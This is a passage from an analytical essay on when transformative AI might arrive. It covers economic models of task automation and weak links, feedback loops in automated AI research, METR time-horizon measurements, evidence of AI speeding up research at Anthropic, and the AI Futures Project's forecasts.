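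In this economy, growth depends on how quickly the share of work left to people shrinks. For output to double every 2.5 years, that share has to halve every 2.5 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. At that rate, the toy formula gives growth of 1.7% a year, close to the actual 2% a year for US income per person. The match is partly luck, since the toy economy has no capital and the estimates of automation come from queries to ChatGPT. But the example illustrates how machines can take over most of the old tasks without growth speeding up.

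Faster automation has a very different effect. Suppose AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing 40% in one year. It would cross Davidson's gap at about that pace if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year and each tenfold increase added an equal share of tasks. The work left to people falls from 80% to 60%, so output rises by a third. The economy would be growing fast enough to pass Cotra's test while people still did most of the work. This helps explain GATE's high growth at low levels of automation. Growth this fast requires companies to put each new ability to use within the year.

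### When tasks can partly replace each other

Real production is more flexible than a recipe. A company with unlimited free analysis might need fewer sales visits, for example. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions. As σ rises towards 1, having more of one task makes up for having less of another more easily, though every task remains essential. If AI supplies its tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

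[1/(1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ)) if displaced workers move to other tasks

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)) if they do not

Davidson's best guess corresponds to σ = 2/3, and GATE's default to about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Assumption | Output if AI does 50% | Output if AI does 90% | Share AI must do for a 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, workers move | 2 times | 10 times | 94% |
| σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 99.8% |
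| σ = 0.3, workers move | 2.7 times | 27 times | 86% |
| σ = 2/3, workers stay | 4 times | 100 times | 75% |
| σ = 2/3, workers move | 8 times | 1,000 times | 60% |

Moving workers to other jobs matters about as much as flexibility. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI does all cognitive labour, which is a third of GDP, and their formula gives a 19% rise in output before rounding down. If the displaced workers instead doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, output would rise by about 48%. In practice, an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the actual gain probably lies between the two, at least for the first few years.

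The table also leaves out buildings and machines. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI with no additional physical capital would raise GDP about sixfold. The full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the increase at about fourfold. Spread over ten years, these increases would mean growth of 15% to 20% a year. Even AI that did all cognitive work would therefore fail the growth test until people or robots had built many more factories and machines.

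Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, and these simulations do let workers move. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth eventually explodes but is only about 10% by 2040. Jones gives 13% in a later version. Both figures would be extraordinary by historical standards, but they are less than half of what Cotra's test requires.

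The historical basis for these simulations is fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do in US private business. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers suggest, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations usefully show that growth can accelerate slowly, but they are weak evidence about when it will accelerate.

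### Redesigned work and fast-growing sectors

Companies could reorganise their work around what AI does well, and drop steps that exist only because people do the work, instead of keeping today's tasks and replacing people one task at a time. That would raise the share of the work AI can do, and perhaps the elasticity too. Farming has changed in a similar way. Jones and Tonetti point out that farmers still till the soil, but have gone from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a tractor guided by GPS.

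Redesign has usually been slow. Conversable Economist recounts that Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and city life. In a more recent example from Jones, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because the job involves more than reading scans. Companies built around AI from the start might adapt faster than hospitals, since they have no old routines to replace.

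Another reply is that the fastest-growing parts of the economy may not need the tasks that AI finds hardest, so those tasks need not hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples include teaching kindergarten and calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor makes this argument in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

A small sector can quickly dominate the economy. Suppose one sector makes up 5% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After a little over three years, the whole economy is growing by 32% a year. This assumes that the price of the sector's output doesn't fall. Computing also grew enormously, but its share of the economy barely changed because each unit became so cheap. A sector could delay this by using most of its own output, as robots that build robot factories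 would, though it would still need land, energy and permission to build.

### Evidence from 2026

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to Taylor's (2026) summary in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. If price were the main obstacle, AI should soon have a large effect on the economy.

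Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, about 17% of a 40-hour week. If everyone saved as much and spent the time equally well on the rest of their work, output would rise by about 21% under the toy formula, equal to roughly seven years of ordinary growth. This is optimistic, because some of the saved time goes on checking AI's work.

A gain of this size would take time to reach national statistics. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, lasting effects of current language models would probably take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity, because businesses first have to adapt. Modest growth so far is therefore consistent with both weak links and slow adoption. Slow adoption delays the gains from today's AI, whereas weak links limit those gains even after everyone has adopted it.

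### How unbalanced can transformative AI be?

If displaced workers move to the work AI can't do and physical capital keeps up, AI could pass the growth test over ten years while leaving 6% of the work to people under fixed proportions, or 40% under Davidson's elasticity. If displaced workers don't move, AI would have to do nearly all the work to pass under Jones and Tonetti's elasticity.

The gaps also have to be in work that more people can speed up. Additional staff could handle many more client meetings, but they can't make a ten-year drug trial finish in one year. Extraordinary skill at one task can't make up for many missing ones either. Proving harder theorems doesn't increase s, and the formulas already assume that AI does its tasks in unlimited amounts.

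The boom would eventually end if there were some tasks AI could never do. If AI could never do 5% of tasks, output in the toy economy could rise at most 20-fold. Output could double every 2.5 years for nearly 11 years before reaching that limit, after which growth would depend on how quickly people improve at the remaining work.

A much more uneven system could be transformative under the looser definitions that don't require faster growth. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-driven medical research might give people decades more of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on GDP. Weak links also make harm easier, because damaging one essential link is enough to do great harm, while large benefits require improving nearly all of them. Jones's example, in the journal abstract that Taylor reproduces, is a malicious user who could attack the financial system with AI that is superhuman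 at software engineering.

Davidson's best guesses give a rough idea of how much time an unbalanced system could save on the growth test. If the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 60% takes 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement for full AGI. That would bring the date forward by 3.6 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 1.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Reaching 94% takes about half as much compute as reaching 100%, which saves only four to seven months.

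## AI that automates AI research

Those figures assume that AI has to do a large share of the economy's work itself. A system that could only do AI research would do almost none of that work, but it could build broader systems that could do it. This makes AI research the leading candidate for an unbalanced route to TAI. A better way to train models can help with every task they do, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which doesn't help a model run a warehouse. Drexler made an early version of this argument in 2019, but he described a collection of research services rather than a single system.

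AI companies can also automate their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt the technology, and they need relatively few researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computers used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The first AIs to do this research might think very slowly, though. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

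AI that automates AI research could bring transformative AI forward because a model needs fewer abilities to do research than to do everything. It can therefore start doing research earlier, and once it does, effective compute grows faster. This route doesn't make the training run cheaper, because the systems that currently do the most AI research are the companies' largest general models.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

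Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software again. But improvements also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates without new hardware if r is above 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles efficiency, and slows if r is below 1.

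The worked example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, two researchers will need three months for the first and four researchers will need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

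Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so under the formula, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the process at some point, but nobody knows where.

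In the first case, the research needed for each doubling triples every time, which gives r = log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. In the second it grows by half, and r is 1.71. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "fizzle" and "foom".

The date of TAI also depends on how much the software still has to improve after AI takes over the research. The table applies the formula to three possible amounts of remaining improvement, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

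| Further improvement needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 100-fold | 18 months | 7 months | 2.6 months |
| 10,000-fold | 12 years | 13 months | 2.7 months |

If the gap is small, TAI could follow soon even if r is below 1, because slowing progress would still deliver a 100-fold improvement in a year and a half. If the gap is 10,000-fold, like the one between 20% and 100% of tasks in Davidson's 2023 model, closing it could take a few months or more than a decade, depending on r.

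Estimates of r vary widely. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates they cite run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard logic problem. They adjusted upward for gains that these estimates miss, such as entirely new abilities, and guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the AI systems doing the research would not.

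### METR's time horizons

The evaluation group METR publishes the most widely used measure of how close AI is to automating AI research. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

On METR's original set of tasks, time horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

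If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow from the roughly 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028. But these horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which isn't enough to replace anyone unless somebody can easily tell the successes from the failures. The figures are also less reliable for long tasks than for short ones, because METR often has to estimate how long a person would take.

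Cotra, who now works at METR, found it hard to forecast even a year of this trend. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, she predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. That estimate was imprecise, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

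Cotra suggested that time horizons might grow faster as they get longer, because long projects break into pieces more easily than short ones. It makes no sense to split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a month's work into smaller jobs. Agents that reliably do two weeks of work might then complete projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

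### Checkable work and judgment

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that a single time horizon can't show how greatly AI performance differs between kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be four times longer. On checkable tasks, an agent can write tests, fix whatever fails them, and repeat this for weeks, so its mistakes rarely ruin the project.

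Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

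By his account, little AI research is easy to check. Agents can cheaply test a faster version of a known program, an internal tool or a new prompt. Most other experiments are expensive to run, or require judgment about what to try and what the results mean. Faster coding may therefore do little to speed up research. Ordinary software development has a similar problem. A study that Ars Technica covered in October found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the time people needed to review the code cancelled out the gains.

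Experimental code needs less polish than product code, so review should be less of an obstacle in research. Greenblatt also thought that much current progress comes from fairly uninspired work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could still speed it up considerably. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he had lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He raised it to a little under 30% after these trials and several models that exceeded his expectations.

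Recent tests of AI models' judgment have had mixed results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Preliminary results from P-Zero Research were better. On research tasks with checkable answers, Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts at research taste, the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

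In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts. P-Zero's results suggest that AI may reach that point sooner, although its experts may not have been as good as the top researchers at AI companies. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of the judgment that research requires. Designing an evaluation from scratch takes more judgment, which may explain why the models did worse on METR's test.

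### How much faster is research going?

Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI was already doing, and published a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. These percentages don't measure how much faster the research went. For example, if AI did a quarter of the work without taking up any of the researchers' time, and they did the rest at their old speed, the same researchers would get only about 1.33 times as much done.

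METR looked at the speed of progress instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

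When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

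Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If software normally provides between half and two thirds of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.

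Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose that the two matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power)

Tripling the output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allowed for uncertainty about the software figure and got a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate of the labour speed-up to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

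The two figures agree surprisingly well, but both are very uncertain. Staff may overestimate the help they get, and METR's estimate of overall progress may be too high.

### Experiments need computing power

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to run. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI show how much difference this could make in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research costs:

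r = log 3 / (⅔ log 3.7 + ⅓ log 2.3) ≈ 0.96

This value is just below the threshold when both inputs grow. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, only the number of researchers grows. Researchers have a third of the weight, so the effective value falls to about 0.32. Each doubling of efficiency would then take more than four times as long as the last. If the first doubling took one month, a tenfold improvement would take over three years and a 100-fold improvement centuries.

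Ho and Whitfill stress that their data is poor. For example, OpenAI benefits from ideas that academics and other companies develop, and leaving out this research probably makes the estimate of r too low. Their estimates based on published papers, before the same correction for computing power, have central values above 1 but very wide ranges. They suggest that companies give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much progress each group makes.

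Eth and Davidson expected automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Developers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or focus on scaffolds and prompts, which take little computing power to test.

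Better research taste would also partly make up for a shortage of computing power, because researchers would learn more from each unit of it. But small experiments may not reveal methods that work only in large models. Each past increase in computing power let researchers look for such methods at a new scale, and they couldn't keep doing this with a fixed stock of chips.

Training runs cause another delay, because AI researchers can't use some of their improvements until they have trained a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson respond that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

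So far there is no clear sign that progress has hit such a limit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. However, Anthropic was still adding computing power, so METR's observation doesn't test what would happen with a fixed supply. The observation is more relevant to when TAI arrives than to the dispute about r, because companies are unlikely to stop buying chips when AI takes over their research.

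### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has repeatedly used this kind of evidence to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace the human researchers as well.

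In April 2025, the group's model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder. The group's December version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had. The change came more from better modeling of how AI speeds up research than from new evidence. The new version predicted that AI would help less before full automation.

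The December model extrapolates METR's time horizons until they are long enough for an Automated Coder. It slows the trend to account for weaker growth in computing power and staff, and speeds it up to account for AI's help with research. It also allows for the possibility that each doubling gets easier at long horizons. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median was late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was later, 2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

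In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the original scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

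In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR updated its tasks and tested new models, both thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of what an Automated Coder requires, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

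That change shows how much the method depends on a guess about the required time horizon. At a doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months without any new progress. By August the group was also extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, because the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide is easier to specify than the time horizon it would need.

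METR's assessment of Anthropic then moved the forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, roughly the result if AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. In Kokotajlo's August version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines of the forecasters, yet in August even he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

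They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
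| Run the full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the simulations also have to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The methods that extend a trend don't account for AI speeding up research further, so their dates could be too late.

Most of the methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate of 1.7 matters most. If METR's figure for all developers is closer to the truth, and AI again accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The December forecast moved later because the group expected little help from AI before full automation, and the November forecast moved earlier because METR found a lot of it. A better measurement of that help could move the dates again in either direction.

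### From an Automated Coder to TAI

An Automated Coder could exist inside one company while the world economy grows at its usual rate. The company would still need people to choose experiments and interpret the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher would remove that need, but might have little knowledge of law or medicine. The group's next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November the forecasters gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even this AI would not meet Cotra's growth test until businesses adopted it and people or robots built enough factories and machines.

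Nobody knows how quickly these steps would follow one another. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. That left a 40% chance that superintelligence would not arrive within three years of AI taking over all the coding.

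Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy rather than research. They also argued that research and development had caused only a modest part of past productivity growth, and that a researcher's job requires so many abilities that an AI able to do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. If so, AI would already be transforming the economy by the time it fully automated research, and automating research first would save little time.

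The evidence from Anthropic weakens the second part of this argument. If METR is right, AI greatly sped up progress there before it could replace the company's researchers, and well before it had taken over most other jobs. Even if the first part is true and most of the value comes from broad automation, automated research could still shorten timelines by making the necessary systems available sooner.

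By a rough calculation, if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach Cotra's medium-horizon estimate in about 5.2 years, or 2031. If AI made that growth 1.7 times as fast, and the speed-up held steady and spread to every leading developer, the wait would fall to about 3.0 years, a saving of a little over two. A 1.3-fold speed-up would save 1.2 years. The saving would be larger if AI's contribution keeps growing, as the AI Futures Project expects, and smaller if the growth of computing power slows.
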